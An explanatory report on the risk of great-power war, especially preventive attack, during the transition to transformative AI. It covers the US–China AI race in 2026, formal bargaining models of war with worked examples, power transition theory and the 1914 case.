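# Great-power war risk in the transition to transformative AI, and the role of preventive attack

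## Preventive attack, transformative AI and the current state of the race

A preventive attack uses force, cyberattack or sabotage to weaken a rival that is not about to attack, before an expected shift in power. The standard example is Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. Iraq had no bomb, and Israeli leaders did not want to wait until it had one. Some security analysts now think that advanced AI could give a government the same kind of reason to attack an opponent much stronger than Iraq was. If a rival's AI programme seemed likely to make that rival far more powerful within a few years, a government might prefer to wreck the programme, or even go to war, while it still could.

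The worry is about great powers, which are states strong enough to defend their interests against any other state and shape events far outside their own region. The United States and China matter most because their companies lead in AI. Both have nuclear weapons, as does Russia.

### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whatever kind of system produces the change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower term for AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares AGI with the most competent humans. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*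 (2025), Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND also requires that the system can improve itself without human help.

That extra condition matters a good deal for war and peace. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation can help build a better one, and progress might become very fast. The result could be superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. They also allow that superintelligence might develop slowly, which would give states time to adapt.

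The last of these terms has recently become ambiguous in official American usage. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new name covers the same technologies as the old one. A White House document that uses "super intelligence" may therefore be referring to existing AI systems, such as ordinary chatbots.

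### Preventive attack, preventive war and preemptive attack

Mueller deliberately defines preventive attack loosely. The definition covers armed force and associated means, such as cyberattacks, that a state uses to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to eliminate a threat. It excludes the tools of normal peaceful competition, including trade policies such as American limits on chip sales to China, even though those limits are meant to slow Chinese AI.

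A state starts a preventive war because fighting now looks better than fighting, or giving way, later. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is an example. No Iraqi attack was imminent, and the Bush administration argued that waiting would be more dangerous than acting. The administration called its policy preemption, but in the stricter usage a preemptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack.

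The law treats preemptive and preventive attacks differently. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Many lawyers extend self-defence to cover an attack that is plainly imminent, but far fewer extend it to a danger that may appear years later. Mueller writes that a preemptive war may be legal, but a merely preventive one usually is not. After the Osirak raid, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel, with the United States voting in favour. A missile strike on a data centre where a rival was training a new model would face the same legal difficulty, since training a model is not an armed attack. The law is less settled for covert action, because lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack amounts to a use of force.

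A government that decided to act against a rival's AI development would have many ways to do it. AI development depends on laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models' software and a fairly small number of skilled people. Each is vulnerable to a different kind of harm. Mueller's list of means includes long-range missiles, cyberattack, sabotage, assassination, threats and psychological warfare. States have used, or considered using, nearly all of these to stop others from getting nuclear weapons.

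In practice, the methods differ in how destructive and outrageous they are, which affects how hard the victim will hit back, and in how easily the victim can tell who was responsible. A missile strike on a data centre does visible damage and leaves little doubt about who launched it. A subtle corruption of training software might go unnoticed for months, and even then the victim might be unable to prove who did it. Covert methods also take few resources, and Mueller points out that such an attack can be worth trying even when it will probably fail. The likelihood of "preventive attack" therefore depends heavily on the method one has in mind, and quiet sabotage of a rival's AI programme is much easier to imagine than a bombing campaign against a nuclear power.

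### The race between the United States and China in late 2026

American companies have the best models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 47. Ahmed puts the Chinese lag at six to seven months and says it may grow to nine. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of about seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's estimate, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out.

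Estimates in percentages give a different impression. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%. Both figures are hard to reconcile with an index on which the Chinese model scores more than a quarter lower. The tests and dates differ, and a percentage depends on how hard the test is. Two models that both answer nearly every question will look equal, however far apart they would be on harder work. Test difficulty affects a lag in months less, because the lag is measured from the date when American models reached the same score. The estimates in months also agree with one another much more closely. About seven months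 is probably the best single figure for public models, and the true lead may be somewhat longer.

The American lead is wider in computing capacity. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top US laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, the institute calculated that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about six and a half months of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this helps little while advanced chips and memory are scarce.

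The Chinese position therefore depends partly on American technology, and American companies and officials are trying to cut off access to it. Ahmed reports tighter US rules on renting chips. Anthropic has early evidence that its countermeasures reduced the data distillers harvested by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. The gap could widen towards 13 months if the measures hold, but Chinese laboratories can keep following closely if they fail.

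Companies build the leading models in both countries. In China, they include large technology firms (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended that the government acquire AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Two years later, the US government still leaves its developers largely to regulate themselves, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, with commitments that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe as voluntary in *AISN #83*. In December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board reviews of their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US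 administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Light regulation at home goes together with heavy government involvement in the rivalry. The White House named its AI plan "Winning the Race". JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the American and Chinese governments have both taken extraordinary steps to speed up their own industries and, at times, to deny the other side what it needs. American strategy concentrates on the most capable models, while Chinese strategy increasingly concentrates on spreading cheap, good-enough AI through the economy and selling it abroad. Mueller regards the Chinese AI sector as the more centrally controlled of the two. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks.

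### How fast progress is moving

Speed is harder to measure than the gap. Some of the best recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which in November 2026 made public the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a very large body of text. To measure the loss, researchers take text that the model has not seen and record the probability that it gave to each token that really came next. The log-perplexity *L* over *N* tokens is the average

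*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

and a lower value means better prediction.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

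This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. The data cover thirteen models from one company, tested on that company's code, and the steep part of the curve covers less than a year. Loss also does not capture what a model gains after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

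A broader measure shows a smaller jump. METR also studied Anthropic from the inside and found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. About 80% of that acceleration could come from the use of AI in research, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). OpenAI attributes its own acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The cause matters because gains from a one-off investment may fade, while gains from AI that helps to build AI could compound.

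Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks and influential forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives this some support. It reports that by October 2026 agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that humans remained central to the work. But that rate had doubled from 23% in March. Naam's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the most extreme forecasts than to the claim that progress is fast.

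Faster progress also widens the capability gap between China and the leader, even if China's lag in months stays the same. If annual progress doubles, a rival seven months behind trails by about twice as much capability as before.

### The argument for expecting preventive attack

Mueller considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to a race for AGI. The argument that the race could lead to one has six premises:

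1. **A large shift in power is coming.** Whoever gets far enough ahead in AI will gain a great deal of economic and military strength over everyone else, and quickly.
2. **The shift would threaten the loser's vital interests.** Falling behind would endanger the state's survival, or at least its standing as a leading power, and not merely its prosperity.
3. **No promise can remove the threat.** The winner could pledge to leave the loser alone, but it would later have both the power and the motive to break its word, which political scientists call a commitment problem.
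4. **Force could stop the shift.** An attack, whether open or covert, would halt the rival's programme or delay it long enough to matter.
5. **The cost would be bearable.** The attacker could expect to survive the retaliation and to end up better off than if it had waited.
6. **Leaders will believe all this in time.** They must reach these conclusions while an attack could still work. They need not be right: a government that wrongly believed the first five premises might attack anyway.

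## Why an expected shift in power can cause war

A war between the United States and China would be terrible for both, so almost any deal should suit both governments better. The same is true, on a smaller scale, of nearly every war. Political scientists have a fairly good explanation of why rational governments fight anyway, and part of it shows how a state could go to war over power that its rival does not yet have.

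### Why some deal should always beat war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives a simple case. Two players have $100 to divide. Either can start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player ($50 minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

In general, let everything in dispute be worth 1. Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability *p*, and fighting would cause losses worth *a* to A and *b* to B. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Any peaceful division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better for both than war. This bargaining range has width *a* + *b*, so a more destructive war leaves more peaceful deals that both states would prefer to it. Even a state that is certain to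 win would do better to demand most of the winnings without fighting.

A good explanation of war therefore has to identify what prevents the two sides from making a deal. The lack of a world government to stop an attack is not enough to explain war, and neither is each side's expectation that it will gain more than it loses. A rival's growing strength is not enough either, because a rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak and so has every reason to buy the other side off. Fearon considers three obstacles to a deal: private information, indivisible goods and commitment problems.

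Private information matters because each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that its rival does not, and has reasons to bluff about them or hide them. In 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had much better intelligence than Russia, but it could not have convinced the Russians by boasting, and explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia conceded too little, and Japan attacked.

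A good is indivisible if the two sides cannot share it, like a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon doubts that indivisible goods cause many wars, because governments can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that an indivisible good is really a case of the commitment problem. If war would give one side the throne with a probability of 60%, the two sides could draw lots at the same odds and avoid the losses of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw might go to war anyway.

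Powell also thinks that private information gives an odd explanation of some wars. If uncertainty about the enemy were the only cause, learning more about the enemy should make war less likely. But in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that nothing it could accept would satisfy Hitler. It had made concessions while it was still unsure what would satisfy him.

### Why the rising state cannot promise restraint

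In a preventive war, the commitment problem is between a declining state, which expects to lose relative power, and a rising state, which expects to gain it. Both would prefer a promise of restraint from the rising state to a war, but no court or police force could make the rising state keep its promise once power had shifted.

Fearon concludes from this that a declining state may fight to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the danger in Fearon's account was that Iraq would control enough oil to gain a great deal of leverage over countries that depended on it, although nobody in Washington expected Saddam Hussein to invade the United States. Similarly, China might fear that a much stronger United States could dictate terms on Taiwan, trade or Chinese politics without attacking.

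An expected shift in power can cause war even without malice or misunderstanding. In Fearon's model, both governments know each other's aims and agree about who would win. They can both want peace and still go to war, because the one gaining power cannot commit to how it will act once it is stronger.

The declining state may well be the stronger of the two, as when a country leads in AI but expects a rival to catch up. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, though they think both are unlikely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the same theory and argues that the risk is significant. The theory only gives conditions for war, and the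 disagreement is about how closely AI would meet them.

### When the declining state should fight

The condition for a preventive war, derived in full below, is Fearon's, restated from the declining state's perspective and with a lower limit on how badly peace can turn out.

Let everything in dispute, now and in all future periods, be worth 1 in total. The weight on the future, *d*, is between 0 and 1. A benefit in the next period counts *d* times as much as the same benefit today. The current period then makes up 1 − *d* of the total value, and all later periods together make up *d*. With *d* = 0.9, the present is worth 10% of the total and the future 90%.

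If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability *p*₁, and the winner permanently keeps everything at stake. The war also does the state harm equal to a share *k* of those stakes, so fighting now is worth *p*₁ − *k*.

If the declining state waits, the most the rising state can give it in the current period is everything in dispute, which is worth 1 − *d*. After that, the declining state's chance of winning falls to *p*₂. The rising state makes all the offers, so it offers only what the declining state could get by fighting then, *p*₂ − *k*. If that number is negative, the declining state would rather give up everything in dispute than fight, and it gets 0. The future is therefore worth *d* × max(0, *p*₂ − *k*) to the declining state, where "max" means the larger of the two numbers.

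The declining state fights when

*p*₁ − *k* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(0, *p*₂ − *k*)

Four cases show how it works. In all of them *d* = 0.9 and *p*₁ = 0.6.

| Case | Cost of war, *k* | Later odds, *p*₂ | Worst possible peace | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 | War |
| Small shift | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.415 | Peace |
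| Large shift, very costly war | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Peace |
| The same, with survival at risk | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.035 | War |

The large shift leads to war even though there are deals both states would prefer. If war would also reduce the rising state's payoff by 0.2, any permanent division that gave the declining state between 40% and 80% would be better for both than war. But both know that from the second period on, the rising state can push the declining state's share down to 20%.

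A costlier war restrains the declining state less than one might expect, at least at first. Where *p*₂ is larger than *k*, the condition rearranges to

*p*₁ − *d* × *p*₂ > (1 − *d*)(1 + *k*)

and the cost hardly matters when *d* is close to 1. A costly war makes fighting now less attractive, but it also lowers what the declining state can extract later, because its threat to fight is worth less. With the large shift in the table, war remains the better choice until *k* reaches 0.5. Above that, the declining state does better to take what it can today and lose everything in dispute later.

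Nuclear weapons push *k* far above that level. Once *k* exceeds *p*₁, fighting has a negative expected value, and no shift in power can justify it so long as the worst outcome of peace is losing what the two states are disputing. But *k* is an expected loss, and it depends on the method of attack. Quiet sabotage with a small chance of nuclear retaliation has a much lower *k* than a volley of missiles.

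The last row drops the assumption that peace cannot be worth less than 0. If the rising state could later threaten the declining state's survival, it could try to push the declining state down to −0.20. The declining state would get −0.15 instead, because it would fight rather than accept less than war would then be worth (0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15). Waiting is therefore worth 0.10 − 0.135 = −0.035, which is less than fighting now, so war returns. The result still holds if defeat in war also brings the extra loss of 0.20, because fighting now is then worth −0.03 and waiting −0.08.

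Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that AI could produce this fear. Foreign governments might expect the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position. If they also expected it to use that advantage to threaten their countries' survival, they might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent this.

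The fear would have to be extreme, though. Suppose the attacker expects a war to be as bad as losing everything in dispute (*k* = 1). With the other numbers unchanged, a peace worth −0.20 is no longer bad enough to make it fight, and it would have to expect one worse than about −0.56. So a government facing a full-scale nuclear war would have to believe that domination by its rival would be a catastrophe of roughly the same order. Some governments might believe that about their own fall from power, so it is important to specify whose survival is at stake.

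### Why both size and speed matter

The declining state stands to lose more when the shift is larger, and a faster shift leaves less time in which the rising state still has a reason to compensate it.

In the first case in the table, the rising state would have to give its rival 2.2 times the benefits available in the first period to make waiting as good as fighting, which is impossible. Suppose instead that the declining state's chance of winning falls by the same total amount, from 0.60 to 0.40, but in four steps of 0.05. The rising state can then keep the peace by giving its rival 85% of the benefits in the first period, then 80%, 75% and 70%, and 20% from then on. The declining state ends up just as weak, but at no point would it be better off fighting.

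A faster shift also shortens the period in which the rising state can make concessions. The small shift in the table is peaceful with *d* = 0.9. If it takes about a tenth of the time, the present shrinks from 10% of the total value to about 1%, and *d* rises to about 0.99. Waiting is then worth 0.3565, compared with 0.40 for fighting, so the same shift causes a war. This is the main reason to worry about an AI transition that takes months. States have lived through enormous changes in economic power, but usually over decades.

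The arithmetic also suggests how to restore peace:

- The rising state could transfer or give up some of its new strength. In the first case, the declining state prefers to wait if its later odds stay above about 0.53.
- It could slow the shift, which gives it more periods in which to pay.
- It could make a binding promise. A guaranteed third of the benefits from the second period on would be enough, together with everything today. The hard part is making such a promise credible.

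Fearon notes that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, the rising state would have less to gain from its new strength and an early war would be unnecessary. A nuclear arsenal can help the declining state make this commitment, but a threat to start a nuclear war over each concession is hard to believe.

### How much depends on who makes the offers

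The worked example is pessimistic in assuming that the rising state makes all the offers and so keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. If the declining state made the offers, it would keep those savings. In the first case, with war again costing each side 0.2, it could keep 60% of the benefits after the shift. Waiting would be worth 0.64 and fighting 0.40, so there would be no war. The declining state would fight only if its later chance of winning fell below about 0.13.

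Powell shows more generally that war is certain if the shift within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. If the declining state makes the offers, both states are very patient and war destroys a fifth of the value at stake, the declining state's chance of winning has to drop by more than 25 percentage points to meet this condition. If the rising state makes the offers, patient states can fight over almost any lasting shift. Real bargaining usually falls between these two cases. An overwhelming lead in AI would probably bring the rising state closer to making all the offers, because its rival would have little left to bargain with.

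According to Powell, the same mechanism explains some wars in which neither side's economy is growing faster than the other's. If striking first brings a big advantage, a state that waits gives its rival that advantage, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Powell also argues that war can occur without any shift in power, because deterring a rival indefinitely may cost more than fighting it once. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. An AI race with no end point could create a similar burden, although governments that share the rewards of a growing technology have less reason to resent the expense.

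### Bargaining over the source of power

The most serious objection to this theory is that states can negotiate about power itself. In the theory's model, they can divide the benefits but cannot affect the shift in power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, lets them also negotiate over the military resources that determine who would win a war. The rising state can hand over some of these resources now, which leaves it too weak to demand more later. Chadefaux proves that war never occurs in his model, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been.

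States have many times accepted limits on their own power to reduce the risk of war. In the eighteenth century, France kept its navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the fleets of five powers, including a fast-growing American one, and led to the scrapping of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France and West Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a joint authority that could monitor both and fine those who broke the rules. This let West Germany grow richer without France fearing that it was secretly rearming.

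These cases show that such bargains are possible, but they are weaker evidence that the bargains prevented wars. Britain and the United States might well have stayed at peace without a naval treaty, and Japan abandoned the treaty system in the 1930s and went to war with both. Chadefaux reasonably replies that the record understates how often restraint works. Governments choose how many weapons to build, and one that expects a dangerous reaction may build fewer, leaving neither a war nor a treaty to record. Such restraint works only if the rival can see it, and a secret weapons programme raises separate difficulties.

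Chadefaux also identifies conditions under which bargaining over power breaks down, and AI seems to meet nearly all of them. Some sources of strength, such as knowledge and experience, are hard to give away. A country can hand over or destroy chips almost as easily as battleships, but it cannot make its researchers forget how to train a model. Other sources of strength also produce wealth. In Chadefaux's example, China might refuse to slow its economy merely to reassure its neighbours. American AI companies have customers and investors, so a government that held them back for the sake of stability would give up growth as well as military power.

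Unequal patience makes this worse. A rising state that cares mainly about the present will not give up much now for future peace. Chadefaux hypothesizes that the most dangerous pair might be a declining autocracy, whose leaders can think long term, and a rising democracy, whose leaders cannot. An American lead over China would fit that description. But nobody can observe a government's patience directly.

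### Gradual, sudden and uncertain shifts

Another difficulty is that some sources of power cannot be transferred a little at a time. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) studies two states that bargain over territory, where today's division determines each side's chance of winning a war tomorrow. The states avoid war if small transfers of land change those chances only slightly. The stronger side keeps demanding more, but each demand is too small to be worth resisting. If military strength rises steeply with territory, the weaker state can gradually disappear without a battle.

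War becomes possible if one more concession would suddenly make the side receiving it much stronger, as when control of a mountain pass opens the way to the capital. Chadefaux gives a state's first nuclear weapon as a modern example. The two sides cannot compromise on half a bomb, because it would be useless. The risk of war over AI therefore depends heavily on whether AI adds to national power gradually or whether some threshold, such as AI that can rapidly improve itself, would bring a leap. Governments could respond to gradual gains as they occur by adjusting chip exports, access to models or military deployments. It is much harder to see what concession would balance a single training run that might produce superintelligence.

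The model also assumes that fighting settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories of this kind do not explain how fighting could solve the commitment problem without destroying one side. If the loser survives, it can start to rise again. A strike that only delayed a rival's AI programme would be worth less than *p*₁ − *k*, because the attacker would bear the costs and might face the same choice a year or two later.

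Finally, the declining state in the model knows that the shift is coming. Patell and Guest write that a real government would be unsure whether AI can produce a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. The advantage might also be temporary.

Doubts like these can matter a great deal. In the first case in the table, if the declining state's odds might instead stay at 0.60, it should fight only if it thinks the chance of the shift is above one in three. In the last case, where war is very destructive and the state's survival is threatened, the chance has to be above about 53%. These figures are for a state that must attack now or never. A government that can watch its rival's progress and still attack later has even less reason to act early, but one that expects to lose the option soon may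 attack on much weaker evidence than it would like.

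## Power transitions and windows of opportunity between great powers

Bargaining theory explains how an expected shift in power can cause a war. It is less useful for predicting which state will attack, or how far the shift will have gone by then. Political scientists have tried to answer both questions from the historical record, and they disagree. For AI, the disagreement is partly about whether the United States or China would be more likely to strike.

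### Which state starts the war

Power transition theory expects the challenger to attack. A. F. K. Organski introduced the theory in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler developed it in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their account, one dominant state largely sets the rules of international politics and benefits most from them. A weaker state that dislikes the rules has to put up with them until it is roughly as strong as the dominant state. It can then hope to win a war, which makes rough equality dangerous. A satisfied challenger is much less of a threat. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, and the theory's supporters argue that this was because it accepted the order Britain had built.

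A state that is still gaining power would usually do better to wait. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), therefore expects the dominant military power to be the one that starts a war, once it foresees a deep and lasting decline. Where there are several great powers, a declining state can look for allies, and it has to worry that a costly war will expose it to a third power. A state with only one serious rival has less reason to hold back, and Copeland thinks it might attack even if it is only about as strong as that rival.

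According to power transition theory, war between the United States and China is most likely if China is unhappy with the American-led order and catches up in power. Copeland's theory implies that the United States might attack before China catches up. If AI instead put the United States far ahead, China would become the declining state and, according to Copeland's theory, would have a motive to act early. Power transition theory would predict peace in that case, because China would be too weak to expect to win.

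Jack Levy is more cautious about predicting wars from power shifts alone. In *Preventive War*, Levy (2011) treats prevention as a motive that can contribute to a war, and cannot think of any war that it was sufficient to cause by itself. As in the bargaining model, the motive is stronger when the shift is larger and faster. It is also stronger when the declining state expects the shift to be permanent or the rival to exploit it, and weaker when that state has other ways to become safe, such as finding allies or rearming. In the mid-1930s, Britain expected Germany's military advantage to be temporary, and Levy regards this as the critical reason for appeasement.

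Whether a state attacks preventively also depends on the current balance of power. A weak state rarely attacks a stronger one for preventive reasons, because it would probably lose. Levy (1987) points out in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that a state with an enormous advantage also has little reason to attack, because its rival does not yet threaten its position. The preventive motive should therefore be strongest in a state that can still win but expects to lose its advantage.

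Levy's definition of preventive war includes only military force, not covert action, and is much narrower than Mueller's definition of preventive attack. Research on preventive war is therefore a better guide to whether a state would bomb a rival's data centres than to whether it would covertly corrupt their software.

*Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1999) distinguishes a window of opportunity, which is a fading chance to attack successfully, from a window of vulnerability, which is a growing exposure to attack. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both at once. Besides creating a commitment problem, windows make a declining state hurry its diplomacy, which leads to mistakes. Van Evera counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably arose from real or imagined windows. He thinks that large, real windows are rare and that governments often imagine them or exaggerate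 their size.

### How often power shifts lead to war

Organski and Kugler tested their theory on pairs of leading powers between 1860 and 1975, measuring strength by gross national product. War broke out in five of the ten cases in which one state was overtaking the other, and in none of the other ten. This pattern rests on only twenty observations and depends on which states count as contenders for dominance.

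In the early 1980s, many Americans feared that new Soviet missiles had opened a window for a first strike. *Windows of Opportunity* (Lebow 1984) concluded that states mostly do not exploit such windows. For example, Germany did not attack Russia in 1905, when Russia was losing a war to Japan and facing a revolution at home. But Levy objects that Lebow mostly examined states that had a favourable military balance, rather than states that feared losing one. A state that has an advantage and does not fear decline can keep that advantage without attacking.

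Statistical studies have had trouble measuring that fear. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, found that the preventive motive was often present but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Levy criticises such studies for using a single index of national power, built from figures such as population, steel production and military spending. The index rises smoothly, while the changes that frighten governments are often sudden. It would not have registered the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway, which alarmed Japan in 1904, or Iraq's nuclear programme.

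*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) came closer to testing the theory itself. It uses a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, and substitutes these forecasts for leaders' expectations. It finds that a state was more likely to start a war when its rival was more likely to win a future one. This is better evidence for a preventive motive than a correlation with past growth, but forecasts made by political scientists decades later may differ a good deal from what leaders believed at the time.

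In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) roughly estimates that 29% of 79 interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33%. His data could not separate the two types. He counted a war as one or the other if a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. This rule leaves out attacks by states that want to change the order but also fear decline, as Japan did in 1941. Because the data cover only wars, they cannot show how many power shifts passed peacefully.

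Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) has been influential in public debate. It lists sixteen cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. The list cannot support the conclusion that war between the United States and China is 75% likely.

Allison's cases lack a comparison group. According to *The Past and Future of War*, the great powers were at war 95% of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Four of Allison's twelve wars come from those two centuries, when two rivals would quite likely have fought at some point over several decades, whatever happened to their relative power. Allison also chose the cases by judgement, and famous wars are easier to notice than rivalries that faded away.

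Allison's coding of the cases is doubtful as well. He treats Japan as a rising power that threatened to displace the United States, although the American economy was roughly five times as large as Japan's in 1941. For the First World War he pairs a rising Germany with Britain, but Russia was the rising power that most worried German generals. Neither of the two cases since 1945 led to war. The Cold War is an encouraging precedent, but the other case, the rise of a reunified Germany among its own allies, hardly resembles the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

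A state's political system might also affect whether it starts a preventive war. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, argued that no democracy had ever done so, and that declining democracies choose accommodation, alliances or rearmament instead. Levy thinks this is too strong but accepts that democracies are probably more reluctant. An elected leader suffers the political damage from a war immediately but can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor.

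On balance, fear of decline seems to make war more likely, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. In the two most instructive cases, leaders left a clear record of what they feared.

### Germany in 1914

In the summer of 1914, Russia was beginning to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% and was building railways that would bring troops to the German border much faster. The work was due to be finished around 1917. These changes threatened Germany's war plan, which sent most of the army against France first and relied on Russia needing about six weeks to attack in strength. German military leaders thought they could beat Russia alone for years to come, according to Levy. They feared that by 1917 they would no longer be able to beat Russia and France together.

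Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told colleagues in 1912 that war was unavoidable and that sooner was better. During the July crisis he argued that Germany would never again have as good a chance. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg later said that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". He recalled the military's claim that "today war is still possible without defeat, but not in two years!" (quoted in Van Evera).

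The Germans were right that the Russian programme was real, since Russia's parliament had voted on it. They had much weaker grounds for thinking that Russia would attack once it was ready, or that Germany could win quickly in 1914. Van Evera's article *Cult of the Offensive* (1984) describes how European soldiers overlooked the lessons of the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, in which new weapons had greatly strengthened the defence. This mistake made both kinds of window look larger, because a strong defence made a quick German victory unlikely in 1914 but also gave Germany less to fear from a Russian attack in 1917. Germany could also have enlarged its army further, since it conscripted a smaller share of its young men than France did.

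Historians still argue about how much fear of Russia mattered. Fritz Fischer saw the war as a German bid for world power and rejected the preventive label, because Russia was not planning to attack. Levy replies that a preventive motive depends on what the attacker believes, whatever the target intends. Other historians emphasise domestic politics, since many German conservatives feared the rise of the Social Democrats and hoped a war would strengthen their own position. Others spread responsibility among Vienna, Belgrade, St Petersburg and Paris.

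On 29 and 30 July 1914, Bethmann Hollweg and the Kaiser tried to hold Austria-Hungary back from a wider war, then gave up when they learned of Russian military preparations. Copeland interprets this as a manoeuvre to make Russia look like the aggressor. German leaders certainly wanted Russia to mobilise first, partly to keep the Social Democrats' support for the war. But Van Evera thinks the crisis would quite likely have ended peacefully if the governments had not also believed that mobilising first would bring a large advantage.

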